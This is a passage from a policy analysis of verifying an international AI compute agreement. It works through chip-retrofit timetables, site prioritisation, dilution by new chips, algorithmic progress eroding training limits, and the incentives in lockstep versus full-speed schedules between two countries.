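The best-known timetable comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* by Aarne, Fist and Withers, which CNAS published in January 2024. According to Ansari, the paper estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the on-chip mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. Scher and colleagues quote its estimates for defending against a competent state that might cheat but would suffer badly if caught. Good protection would take two to five years to develop, and a weaker version only months.

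If chip companies had started work immediately, the quickest development would have finished in mid-2025. But in November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and estimated that development would take two to five years from then. The technology would therefore arrive between late 2027 and late 2030, and new chips would still need time to spread after that.

Scott Alexander's estimate for Plan A is much shorter, at one to two years, but it only covers getting the monitoring technology ready. Scher and colleagues at MIRI also say "one to two years", but for retrofitting old chips that governments are already tracking, once the technology exists, and they say they are optimistic about that figure. If both estimates are right, preparation and installation together take two to four years. With the longer development time that the MIRI team expects, they take three to seven.

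### Counting by chip

For a fixed stock of chips, the basic formula is

completion time = preparation time + (items to treat ÷ items treated per month).

Suppose A and B can each retrofit 200,000 chips a month. After preparation, A needs 25 months for its 5 million chips and B needs 20 months for its 4 million. But A's chips are four times as powerful as B's, so A brings 400,000 units of compute a month under monitoring, and B only 100,000.

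| Months of installation | A's monitored compute | A's unmonitored compute | B's monitored compute | B's unmonitored compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 million (20%) | 8 million | 0.5 million (25%) | 1.5 million |
| 10 | 4 million (40%) | 6 million | 1 million (50%) | 1 million |
| 20 | 8 million (80%) | 2 million | 2 million (100%) | none |
| 25 | 10 million (100%) | none | 2 million (100%) | none |

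Both governments could complain about this schedule. A would point out that it is opening four times as much compute to inspection every month as B is. B would reply that when B finishes, A will still have 2 million unmonitored units, as much compute as B had at the start. They could finish together if B slowed to 160,000 chips a month, but A would still have five times as much unmonitored compute as B until the last day.

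More workers can shorten the installation but not the preparation. With 18 months of preparation, A would finish after 43 months and B after 38. If each doubled its monthly installation rate, A would finish after 30.5 months and B after 28. Spending on prototypes before the agreement might therefore save more time than spending on extra installation crews afterwards.

The parties could avoid running any unmonitored chips by switching off every chip until a crew had retrofitted it. Each country would then lose, on average, half of its compute during installation. That loss would strongly encourage both countries to finish quickly, but it would also give them a strong reason not to sign the agreement.

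### Counting by site

The comparison changes if the work depends on the number of sites. Suppose A keeps its chips in 50 large data centres and B spreads its chips over 200 smaller ones. If each side can retrofit five sites a month, A needs 10 months and B needs 40. A therefore finishes two and a half years before B, whereas it finished five months after B when the crews worked chip by chip. A brings a million units a month under monitoring and B brings 50,000.

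The time needed for most real work would depend on both the number of sites and the number of chips. Suppose a crew needs one month to set up at each site and another month for every 20,000 chips there. A's sites then need 50 crew-months for setup and 250 for the chips, a total of 300. B's sites need 200 for setup and 200 for the chips, a total of 400. With ten crews each, A takes 30 months and B takes 40.

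The choice of method therefore favours one country or the other. Cameras and devices on outside links mostly add work for each site, which suits A, while enclosures add work for each chip or server, which suits B better. Huawei's Horinger data centre is far smaller than the largest American one, but it is hard to say how closely China resembles B because outsiders don't know how the rest of China's chips are distributed.

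B could also move its chips into fewer buildings. Scher and colleagues propose that owners keep the chips they move and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. But the receiving buildings need enough power and cooling, and a country may have to build more capacity before it can finish moving its chips.

### What else sets the pace?

Engineers would have to prepare and test a separate kit for each of many chip models, and the slowest kit could delay the end of the retrofit. Suppose the kit for 3 million of B's chips is ready at month six, and the kit for the other million is ready at month 24. At 200,000 chips a month, B's crews finish the 3 million at month 21, wait three months, and finish the rest at month 29. If both kits had been ready at month six, the crews would have finished at month 26.

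China would need Nvidia's help to retrofit many of its chips. An H100 checks that its firmware carries Nvidia's signature before it starts, so China could not write its own update. Chinese companies own about 1.5 million H20s and perhaps 470,000 smuggled chips (Epoch AI's median estimate), compared with about 1.25 million Huawei Ascends. China would presumably want to examine any update from Nvidia for a hidden off-switch, and Nvidia would probably need the US government's permission to service smuggled chips. The United States would have less difficulty because its companies mostly use American designs, but it would still want to examine Huawei's firmware before trusting reports from an Ascend.

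Inspectors could be scarce as well. Scher and colleagues mention that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. At the same rate, A's 50 sites would need 100 inspectors and B's 200 sites would need 400. Each country would supply the inspectors for the other's sites, so A would have to find 400 people who understood AI hardware and whom B would admit. Watching the chips day and night would take several times as many.

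Military and intelligence sites will probably take the longest to retrofit. MIRI's draft would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and use more automated monitoring instead, but engineers have not finished developing that monitoring. Until they do, a government must let foreign inspectors in, switch the chips off or leave them unmonitored. Its generals will probably prefer the last option.

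The INF Treaty is a partial model. Its inspectors stayed outside former missile factories, where they could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes X-ray them. Inspectors could similarly measure a data centre's power, heat and network traffic from outside. Scher and colleagues doubt that such measurements alone would give enough assurance. They also concede that different rules for different sites might seem unfair to the parties.

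### Which sites should come first?

Suppose 20 of B's 200 sites hold 70% of its chips, and crews still retrofit five sites a month, whatever their size. If they start with the largest sites, they bring 70% of B's compute under monitoring in four months. If they choose sites at random, they can expect to reach only 10% in that time. Either way, they finish all 200 sites in 40 months.

This advantage depends on large sites taking no longer to retrofit than small ones. If the time depends only on the number of chips, a month's work covers 200,000 chips wherever they are, and the crews should start with the most powerful chips. In general, they should go first to the sites where a month's work brings the most compute under monitoring.

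China should retrofit its smuggled chips first, even though their owners have the best reasons to hide them. At 200,000 chips a month, it could retrofit all 470,000 or so in less than two and a half months if the owners came forward, which would cover 660,000 H100-equivalents. Its H20s would take seven and a half months and add only 224,000 H100-equivalents. If the parties measured memory bandwidth instead, China should retrofit the H20s much earlier.

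Leaving small sites until last also gives their owners time to move or hide chips, a drawback of working in stages that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as sites get smaller, so a rival would have the most trouble relocating the sites left until last. If sites were chosen at random, no owner could count on a long wait. It would probably be better to register and seal every known chip at the start, and order only the slower engineering work by size. Inspectors could then visit a few small sites at random to check that the seals were intact.

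### MIRI's consolidation timetable

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that only MIRI's included moving chips into monitored facilities. MIRI's draft gives each country 120 days after the agreement takes effect to locate, list and consolidate all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. The countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and normally give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

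An appendix sets out a more gradual schedule, in which authorities start with the largest clusters. The last column shows how long a cluster at the bottom of each size range would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's training limit.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline for monitoring | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
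| Over 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Over 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines closely match the times in the last column, so a cluster just above each size would come under monitoring at about the time it could finish a prohibited training run. Larger clusters in the same range could finish sooner. Most chips would come under monitoring quickly because they are in a few very large clusters, but most clusters would take much longer.

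The appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the draft itself. Two years seems more realistic because these clusters are hard to find. Even the early deadlines assume that, before the agreement began, governments would already be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and would have trained staff and prepared secure buildings. The large data centres would mostly stay where they are and keep running with added monitoring. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to secure buildings, and international inspectors would accompany the major transfers.

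Under the timetable, all 50 of A's sites would need monitoring on the first day, because each has 200,000 units. So would B's 20 largest sites, which average 70,000. B's other 180 sites average about 3,300 units, so inspectors would have to reach 20 a day for the next nine days. Because the thresholds are in H100-equivalents, a site with weaker chips can also get more time. A cluster of 12,000 chips amounts to 24,000 units in A, which would have to open it on the first day, but only 6,000 in B, which would have until the tenth.

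These deadlines apply to registering chips and getting inspectors to them. The technical retrofit would take much longer. Even if the equipment were ready on the first day, crews retrofitting 200,000 chips a month would finish only about 800,000 in 120 days, which is 16% of A's chips and 20% of B's. Inspectors would have to monitor the remaining chips, or the owners would have to switch those chips off.

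## How do the unit and the share of chips affected change over time?

A retrofit schedule for a fixed stock of chips is only a starting point, because countries keep buying chips while engineers modify the old ones. This growth helps an agreement, since new chips that meet its requirements soon outnumber the old ones. But the agreement weakens as new chip designs fit its unit less well, and as better algorithms let the same chip, including a hidden one, produce more capable models. Algorithmic progress probably matters most and is the hardest to measure. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from threefold to sixtyfold.

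### New chips dilute old ones

Suppose a country's total compute grows by a factor g each year, every new chip meets the agreement's requirements, and no old chip retires. After t years the total is g^t times what it was, while the legacy chips still provide the same amount of compute as before, so

legacy share = 1 ÷ g^t, or g^−t.

The table applies this to Country A, whose stock triples each year, and Country B, whose stock grows by half.

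| Years | A's total compute | A's legacy share | B's total compute | B's legacy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 100% | 2 million | 100% |
| 1 | 30 million | 33% | 3 million | 67% |
| 2 | 90 million | 11% | 4.5 million | 44% |
| 4 | 810 million | 1% | 10 million | 20% |

The country that adds chips more slowly depends more on retrofits. If chip stocks stayed fixed, retrofitting 200,000 chips a month for ten months would bring 40% of A's compute and 50% of B's under monitoring. With these growth rates, the shares become 76% for A and 64% for B, so A overtakes B even though its retrofit rate is unchanged.

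B can fairly reply that dilution reduces the share of legacy chips but not their number. After two years, A's 11% legacy share is still 10 million units, more than twice B's entire stock. The low percentage should be little reassurance to anyone who worries about the absolute amount of unmonitored compute, as MIRI's team does.

Real growth rates probably lie between these two. The American stock would at least double during 2026 if the country keeps its usual share of Nvidia's output. For China, ServerNews, a Russian trade site, reports an Institute for Progress forecast that accessible compute will grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027. Much of the increase is compute rented abroad. Without rented compute, the forecast is growth from 3.6 to 6 million, a factor of about 1.7. If America's stock doubled each year and China's grew at that rate, the legacy share after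 two years would be 25% in the United States and 36% in China. China would still need its retrofits more than the United States would, but by a smaller margin than B does.

Nvidia's last change of generation, from Hopper to Blackwell, shows how quickly new chips can dilute an older generation's share of compute. Blackwells began to arrive in large numbers in early 2025. By that December, Hoppers provided only about a third of the two generations' combined installed compute, based on figures from the Institute for Progress. Yet Hoppers were still the main chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters, so an inspector visiting those clusters would still have found the older generation in nearly all of them.

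Part of the reason is that newer chips are more powerful, so compute grows faster than the number of chips. The performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year and their number of chips 1.6-fold, according to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter's summary of an Epoch AI study. If a national stock grew at the same rates, legacy chips would make up 16% of its compute after two years but 39% of its chips. If the parties promise to cover 80% of a stock, for example, they should say whether they mean 80% of its compute or 80% of its chips.

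The formula also assumes that compliant chips are available from the first day, which is unlikely if the mechanisms inside them take years to develop. Every chip made in the meantime is another legacy chip. If A's stock tripled each year for two years before compliant chips became available, A would have 90 million units to retrofit instead of 10 million. Governments could reduce the problem by allowing deliveries only to monitored sites, where inspectors can at least watch legacy chips, but they would still have to add any usage limits later.

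### Chip lifetimes and production caps

The Institute for Progress finds that earlier generations of chips were used to train frontier models for roughly four years. After that, their owners can still run models on them or sell them, so inspectors can't drop a chip from their list just because it is no longer used for frontier training.

A cap on production removes the dilution. If each country may only replace the chips it retires, g is 1 and the legacy share falls no faster than old chips wear out. The cap also reverses which country has the larger legacy share. A's stock has been tripling every year, so two-thirds of it arrived in the last twelve months and will be among the last to retire. If chips last exactly four years and compliant ones replace them unit for unit, legacy chips would still provide 90% of A's compute two years into the cap, compared with 69% of B's. A would therefore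 depend more on retrofits than B, because it built faster before the agreement.

Negotiators may therefore have to choose between a cap and an easy retrofit. MIRI's draft, which allows for a cap, would need either a thorough retrofit or years of continued inspections at nearly every existing site. Plan A lets compute keep growing, so legacy chips soon become a small share of the total, but each side then has far more compute to misuse if the agreement collapses.

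### The unit ages

According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, an H100 is 3.3 to 6.69 times as fast as an H20 in the number formats used for AI, and 1.52 to 64 times as fast in those used for scientific computing. A chip's value in H100-equivalents, set when an agreement is signed, will therefore be wrong if developers later switch formats.

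This could happen soon with 4-bit arithmetic. Suppose the parties measure speed at 8 bits and all of A's 10 million units are in B300s, which run three times as fast at 4 bits. If developers learn to train large models at 4 bits, A's stock can do three times as much work with no added chips. B gains nothing if it owns Ascend 910Cs and H20s, which have no faster 4-bit mode. The real ratio between the two countries would rise to 15 to 1, while the register still showed 5 to 1.

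The unit could also increasingly favour B. If frontier development came to depend more on running models than on training them, a unit based on speed would understate the usefulness of B's H20s by more each year.

Definitions of AI chips also become outdated. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* counted a chip as relevant to AI only if it scored at least 4,000 on the American measure of processing performance and at least 4 on performance density. Nvidia's best chip in 2021, the A100, was only just above that floor. A treaty that kept such a floor indefinitely would probably eventually cover hardware that nobody buys for AI.

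Falling prices cause the opposite problem for exemptions. MIRI's exemption for clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents covered about $500,000 worth of hardware in mid-2025. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. At that rate, a cluster of the maximum exempt size would cost $84,000 in 2030 and $14,000 in 2035, and many more people could afford one that is never inspected.

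Revising an outdated unit is hard because it can change how much compute a party is counted as having. If the parties in the 4-bit example decided to count a B300 at its full speed, A's declared stock would rise from 10 million units to 30 million. Under a ceiling of 10 million, A would have to switch off two-thirds of its chips. Tripling A's ceiling would avoid this but make its new advantage permanent. The parties could instead apply the new value only to chips delivered after the revision, so that the change didn't immediately put anyone in violation. A would keep the gain on its old chips until it retired them, and B would probably ask for something in return.

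### How fast do algorithms improve?

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a developer needs only 100,000 chips to do what took 300,000 the year before. The measure is convenient but rough, because some improvements help only in large training runs or only with certain tasks.

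The threefold estimate that Scher and colleagues use comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model of how well each predicted text, given its size, training data and date. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. Next-word prediction is easy to measure consistently over a decade, but it is only indirectly related to what governments fear.

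Epoch AI's estimate of December 2025 uses benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. Its researchers combined the results of many tests into one capability scale, compared the scores with training compute, and found a gain of about sixfold a year, with a wide uncertainty interval. Benchmark scores are closer to what the parties to an agreement care about. But they also rise when developers collect better training data or train models for the tests, and it is debatable whether all of that should count as better algorithms.

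A MIRI researcher's estimate from the same month is much higher, at 16 to 60-fold a year. It measures catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute a later developer needs to reach a level that another has already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first because the later developer knows the goal is achievable, can use published methods, and can train on the leader's outputs.

China's position is some evidence that followers need much less compute. According to Institute for Progress figures reported by ServerNews, the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. The institute attributes part of this to distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The comparison doesn't yield a yearly rate, because a country's total compute doesn't reliably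 indicate the size of its largest training run.

Prices are another rough check. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that the price of a model's output falls about 40-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of only 1.4, which leaves a factor of 28 for everything else. Some of that must come from smaller profit margins and more efficient serving, so prices can't establish the rate for training.

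The next table shows two consequences of each rate. The third column gives the time until a hidden 1.5% of a country's chips has as much effective compute as the country's whole stock had at the start. The last column gives the time until a developer can do with 10²² FLOP what used to take 10²⁴. Under MIRI's draft, training is monitored from 10²² FLOP and prohibited from 10²⁴.

| Yearly gain | Source of the estimate | Hidden 1.5% equals the original stock | 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ |
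|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 3.8 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI | 2.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI researcher, low end | 1.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI researcher, high end | 1.0 years | 1.1 years |

After the time in the last column, a cluster of 16 H100s, small enough to be exempt from monitoring, could train the equivalent of a formerly prohibited model in about a week. Scher and colleagues also expect models trained at their upper limit when an agreement takes effect to be more capable, potentially by a lot, than models trained at that scale today.

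### The undeclared 1.5%

The 1.5% in the table is the share of the stock that the AI Futures Project thinks inspectors would fail to trace. It would need about a 67-fold gain to match the original stock (1 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 66.7). The times in the table assume that the hidden stock stays the same size and receives every improvement in algorithms. They look alarmingly short beside the project's calculation, reported in *Introducing Plan A*, that a hidden effort would need somewhat more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

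The two figures have different endpoints. A hidden project that matched its country's original stock would only have reached a past level. To gain a decisive advantage, it would have to do new research and overtake everyone working in the open, who by the mid-2030s would be using large numbers of AIs as able as the most gifted humans. Catch-up rates of 16-fold or more apply while a project has a leader to copy, so they are weak evidence of how fast it could advance after passing the leader.

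The hidden project would also be very small. Plan A estimates that, if the United States enforced its policies competently, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute with a year's preparation. In the version of its scenario where China cheats, China has about 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents and the world has about 200 million. Roughly half of the world's total is used for AI research, so the open research effort starts with about 200 times as much compute as the hidden one. If progress were proportional to compute, the hidden project would need about 200 years to match one year of the open effort's work. If progress rose only with the square root of compute, which is an illustrative assumption, it would need about 14 years. Borrowed algorithms would shorten both times.

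Plan A restricts progress in algorithms partly because a hidden project can copy a published algorithm but cannot copy a data centre. It lets the monitored projects advance mainly by adding chips. If their compute doubled each year while hidden compute stayed the same, a ratio of 200 to 1 would grow to 6,400 to 1 after five years.

A strong objection to the ten-year figure is that the hidden project would start close to the dangerous point and its methods would stay up to date. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the two governments sign in 2029, AI companies would otherwise have fully automated their research in 2030, and Plan A requires all AI research to be published. If the hidden project's algorithms improved threefold a year, its 500,000 H100-equivalents would match the original 100 million in 4.8 years. This would take ten years only if the algorithms improved by a factor of no more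 than about 1.7 a year.

The estimate of a decade therefore depends on governments slowing algorithmic progress to well below the lowest of the three published estimates. They might manage it, since the monitored projects do most of the research and would be under the agreement's rules. Detection would also help, because a project that runs for years gives inspectors and informants many chances to expose it. But the decade comes from the authors' own model, and MIRI's team or a cautious government could reasonably plan for less time.

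Technical progress is another reason for a deadline, besides the hidden 1.5%. *Introducing Plan A* says that chips and algorithms will eventually improve so much that a university's computers could train a dangerous model. The two sides would then get little assurance from counting the chips in large data centres, even if they had found every chip that existed when the agreement was signed. The essay puts that point a few decades away at most and says that preventing it entirely might take authoritarian measures or slower economic growth.

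### Fixed limits or falling ones?

A fixed limit is easy to understand and impossible to manipulate through later bargaining, but it gets weaker every year as algorithms improve. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, both countries could train steadily better models, and so could anyone outside the agreement. This favours the country that is behind. Suppose A's best model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train before the countries signed. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, B could legally train an equally good model after 4.2 years. A could have a better model by then if it had better researchers, but it could no longer use its extra chips for larger runs.

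The parties could make the limit fall automatically. To offset a threefold annual gain, it would fall by two-thirds each year, reaching 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years. No official would have to propose each cut, so a diplomatic quarrel couldn't delay it. The falling limit would favour A, the side ahead at signature, because A could keep running its old models while B would never be allowed to train models as good.

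If the limit falls over time, the parties must also choose how fast. After two years, a threefold annual gain calls for a limit of 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP and a sixtyfold annual gain for 2.8 × 10²⁰, about 400 times lower. Dangerous models become legal if the limit falls too slowly, but if it falls too fast, it prohibits harmless ones and companies will press their governments to leave the agreement. Measuring progress each year would help, but most of the evidence would come from companies with an interest in what the measurements show.

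Periodic review lets the parties use their judgement. Scher and colleagues would let them modify their thresholds after the agreement takes effect. But new decisions need the consent of both the United States and China, so what happens by default when they disagree matters more than how often they meet. If the old limit stays in force, the side that gains as it becomes less effective, probably the follower, can block a cut. If the limit falls unless both agree to keep it, the leader can refuse and force a cut. The parties should consider whom each default favours before choosing one.

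A rule can also take effect only when a measurable event occurs. Plan A does this for phones and laptops. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates that training one frontier model on them would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and laptops in the world today. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, governments would cap it through tradable permits, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they couldn't train AI. At current growth rates, this would happen in the mid-2030s. The trigger works because governments can count phones. It favours neither country much, though the one that makes more consumer electronics would bear more of the cost.

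Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest a trigger based on capability. American officials would first decide how much automation of AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed that level, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. This ties the limit directly to the danger, but someone would have to measure how automated a laboratory's research is, which is much harder than counting phones, and a rival government would have to believe the result. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI this way outweigh the drawbacks.

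Limits on algorithmic research address the cause of the erosion, and even partial success would slow it a lot. If they reduced the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to 1.5, the hidden 1.5% would need more than ten years to match the original stock instead of 3.8. But these limits are the hardest to verify, and they favour the side with more hardware, because the number of chips decides who is ahead when methods stop improving. China has stayed close to the United States with far less compute partly by finding or borrowing more efficient methods, so a research ban would remove one of its main ways of compensating. Plan A offsets this by making the monitored companies publish their research, which helps the country that is behind but also helps anyone with hidden chips.

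A compromise might be to cut the training limit to a third each year by default, let the two governments suspend a cut if both agree, and prohibit only the research most likely to speed up hidden projects. The default could not run for long, because the limit would fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²² in 4.2 years. The parties would then have to start inspecting clusters of 16 H100s or accept that anyone who owned such a cluster could train a model they had agreed to ban.

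## What happens to the schedule when one side is slower?

If one country retrofits its chips more slowly than the other, it would probably be better for each to work at full speed towards its own deadline, and to switch off, under seal, as much compute as it has failed to retrofit on time. The more obvious rule is lockstep, in which neither side starts the next stage until both have finished the present one. But when the faster side also holds more compute, lockstep leaves much more compute unmonitored, nearly all of it on the faster side. MIRI's draft contains most of what the shutdown rule would need but doesn't apply it to delay, and the published accounts of Plan A don't discuss the problem.

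### Which side is slower?

Country A has 5 million chips with 10 million units of compute, and Country B has 4 million chips with 2 million units. Suppose A can retrofit 200,000 chips a month, but B can retrofit only 50,000 because its sites are scattered. Both start on the same day, and neither buys more chips.

| Months | A's chips retrofitted | A's unmonitored compute | B's chips retrofitted | B's unmonitored compute |
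|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.4 million (48%) | 5.2 million | 600,000 (15%) | 1.7 million |
| 25 | 5 million (100%) | none | 1.25 million (31%) | 1.4 million |
| 80 | 5 million (100%) | none | 4 million (100%) | none |

A is four times as fast as B in chips per month, a little over three times as fast in percentages, and 16 times as fast in compute brought under monitoring (400,000 units a month to B's 25,000). But A also has more unmonitored compute than B until the 22nd month, so until then each government could cite a true figure to argue that the other was delaying the schedule.

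The agreement therefore has to specify how it measures delay. The percentage of chips covered is the easiest measure to publish, but a country could look quicker by starting with its weakest chips. If B's first 600,000 chips had only 0.15 units each, like Nvidia's H20, B could report covering 15% of its chips when it had covered only 4.5% of its compute.

### Lockstep and its alternatives

One way to compare the possible rules is to multiply each country's unmonitored compute by the time it stays unmonitored. A million units unmonitored for one month count as a million unit-months. Each country's total is a rough measure of the other country's exposure.

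| Rule | A finishes | B finishes | A's unmonitored unit-months | B's unmonitored unit-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works at full speed | Month 25 | Month 80 | 125 million | 80 million |
| Lockstep by percentage | Month 80 | Month 80 | 400 million | 80 million |
| A works alone until unmonitored compute is equal | Month 100 | Month 100 | 200 million | 120 million |
| Full speed, then A's crews help B | Month 25 | Month 36 | 125 million | 50 million |

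Under lockstep by percentage, A has to slow down to 62,500 chips a month. After a year, both countries have covered 15%, and A has 8.5 million unmonitored units instead of the 5.2 million it would have at full speed. B has 1.7 million either way. The rule is meant to protect A from opening its data centres while B's stay closed, but it leaves B more exposed than A. A's worry is reasonable, because if each side works at full speed, A is completely open by month 25 while B still has 1.4 million unmonitored units. Under lockstep, however, B would face at least 1.4 million unmonitored units in A until month 69.

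Under lockstep, B gains from stalling only if it cares more about hiding its own work than about seeing A's. A may gain more from B's delay than B does, because each month of delay gives A's companies another month to run most of their chips without inspection, and A's government can blame B for it.

A rule that equalises unmonitored compute would suit B much better. A would have to retrofit 4 million chips by itself, which takes 20 months, before each side had 2 million unmonitored units. Both sides would then reduce their unmonitored compute at the same rate, with A slowing to 12,500 chips a month to match B's 50,000. A carries all the risk for the first 20 months, because B retrofits nothing in that time and could then quit without having given anything up. Making B wait also lengthens the schedule. If B started on the first day, the two sides would have equal unmonitored compute in the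 22nd month, at about 1.5 million units each, and both could finish by month 80.

Separate deadlines of month 25 for A and month 80 for B get A's larger stock under monitoring soonest. But they leave A exposed for the 55 months between the two deadlines, and B can gain by stalling because A has no more chips to hold back in response.

Proportional stages deal with part of this problem. A would retrofit four chips for every one of B's, and would start each month's batch only after inspectors had confirmed B's previous one. Both countries could still work at full speed, and if B stopped, A would have retrofitted at most one batch (400,000 units) that B hadn't matched. But A would run out of batches in month 25. It could hold back its last 500,000 chips until B was nearly finished, but this would leave B exposed to a million units for several more years.

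Technical help shortens the schedule most. If A's crews moved to B in month 25 and worked as fast there as at home, B would finish in month 36 instead of month 80. The crews should finish A's chips first, because each one brings four times as much compute under monitoring as one of B's. Help also exposes B's data centres to A's engineers, and B might delay to get more work done at A's expense. Paying a fixed sum for each chip retrofitted would remove most of B's incentive to delay.

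A six-month grace period gives a late country extra time without consequences. Its rival remains exposed to the chips that haven't been retrofitted during that time, and a government that knows about the extra six months in advance will treat them as part of the deadline. Grace periods are better suited to unforeseen accidents, such as a fire at the factory that makes the retrofit kits.

Most penalties require someone to decide that the late country is at fault, which that country will dispute. Switching chips off avoids this dispute. If B should have retrofitted 600,000 chips after a year but has done only 400,000, it would switch off 100,000 units of unmonitored compute, or 5% of its stock, and inspectors would seal the machines until B caught up. A would then be as safe as if B had kept to the schedule, whatever the reason for the delay. The agreement would have to state the amount in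 units of compute, because otherwise B would switch off its weakest chips. Under a harsher version, B would have to switch off every chip it had not retrofitted by month 25. It would lose 69% of its compute, so it would be unlikely to sign.

Better algorithms strengthen the case for retrofitting quickly. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the lowest of the three published estimates, and owners of unmonitored chips get every improvement. If A works at full speed, its unmonitored effective compute peaks in month 14 at 1.6 times the starting level. Under lockstep, it peaks in month 69 at 76 times the starting level, because until then the algorithms add effective compute faster than the retrofits remove it. B's unmonitored effective compute follows the same path whenever B takes 80 months to finish its retrofits. If A's crews help from month 25, B's peak is about seven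 times its starting level.

Lockstep does make sense for switches that let each country stop the other's chips. Under Plan A, as Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes it, American chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running. If retrofits included such a switch, the faster side would become more vulnerable with every chip it finished. After a year, B could stop 4.8 million of A's units, while A could stop only 300,000 of B's. The two countries could install the monitoring as fast as possible but activate the switches at the same pace.

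### Incapacity or stalling?

A government that falls behind can nearly always give a plausible reason. Inspectors can compare its pace with its resources, even though they can't observe its motives. Suppose B has ten crews, and inspectors who watch a few of them find that each retrofits about 5,000 chips a month. B should then retrofit about 50,000 a month. If it reports only 30,000, it has to explain the shortfall of 20,000. A shortage of parts or a batch of faulty kits would leave evidence, such as delivery notes and returned goods. B would find it harder to explain why crews were idle when it had plenty of working kits in stock.

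A government could also stall by hiring too few crews. The agreement should therefore set early targets for orders placed, kits delivered and engineers trained. Inspectors can check these targets months before the first deadline for finished chips. The targets also give honest governments a chance to report a problem early.

Inspectors should also check which chips B retrofits first. Real shortages ought to slow most sites to a similar degree. If B retrofits old chips on schedule while its best training clusters keep running into difficulties, it is probably using those difficulties as an excuse to delay.

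Offering help may be the most useful test of whether B's delay is genuine, because a government that lacks engineers has good reason to accept some. Refusal alone proves little, since B may fear that A's engineers would study its hardware or plant something in it. A could instead offer money, spare parts or crews from a third country. A lack of kits is a poor reason for B to keep inspectors out, because they could count chips and set up cameras immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, found that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology.

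A country that refuses help, inspectors and seals is either stalling or hiding something, and its rival can reasonably treat both the same way. In less extreme cases, inspectors will sometimes misjudge whether a delay is deliberate. An automatic switch-off makes those mistakes less serious, because the inspectors' judgement then decides only whether the slow country should get help or more pressure.

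### Small reciprocal steps

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why two parties may manage a series of small exchanges when neither would trust the other with a large one. In his example, each promises to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. Each is tempted to cheat once the other has paid, so neither wants to go first. If they divide the million into many small contributions, each risks only one contribution at a time, and a party that cheats loses the other's later contributions. Monthly batches of retrofits work the same way, with A risking 400,000 units at a time instead of 10 million.

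Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas analysed the losses from this caution in *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002). In their model, two players repeatedly choose how far to cooperate and can never return to a lower level. If one stops increasing its cooperation, the other can punish it only by stopping too. This threat is weak because the player that stopped first keeps everything it has already received. Neither player will therefore take a large step unless the remaining steps are worth enough to keep the other from stopping.

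A simple version shows how this limits the pace. Suppose that each extra unit of monitoring is worth b to the other country and costs the country that accepts it k, where b is larger than k. A benefit that arrives one step later is worth only a fraction δ of the same benefit now. If each step is a fixed fraction r of the one before, both countries keep going as long as

r ≥ k ÷ (b × δ).

The steps can shrink, but not too fast, because the promise of later steps gives each side its reason to take the present one. If each step must be at least a fraction r of the one before, the first can be no larger than 1 − r of the stock, since all the steps together can't exceed 100%.

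Suppose b is 1 and δ is 0.95. If k is 0.7, the first step can cover 26% of the stock, and the countries cover 90% after eight steps. If k is 0.9, the first step can cover only 5%, and reaching 90% takes 43 steps. So two governments that each think the deal is only slightly better than no deal have to move very slowly, even if neither intends to cheat.

The last chips are the hardest to secure, because no later step depends on them. In this version, the countries approach 100% without reaching it. Lockwood and Thomas found that when the benefits decline smoothly, cooperation levels out short of what would be best for both players, however patient they are. In a retrofit, the last chips would probably be in military and intelligence sites, where k is highest. The parties could hold back some reward, such as permission to expand, until both had finished those sites.

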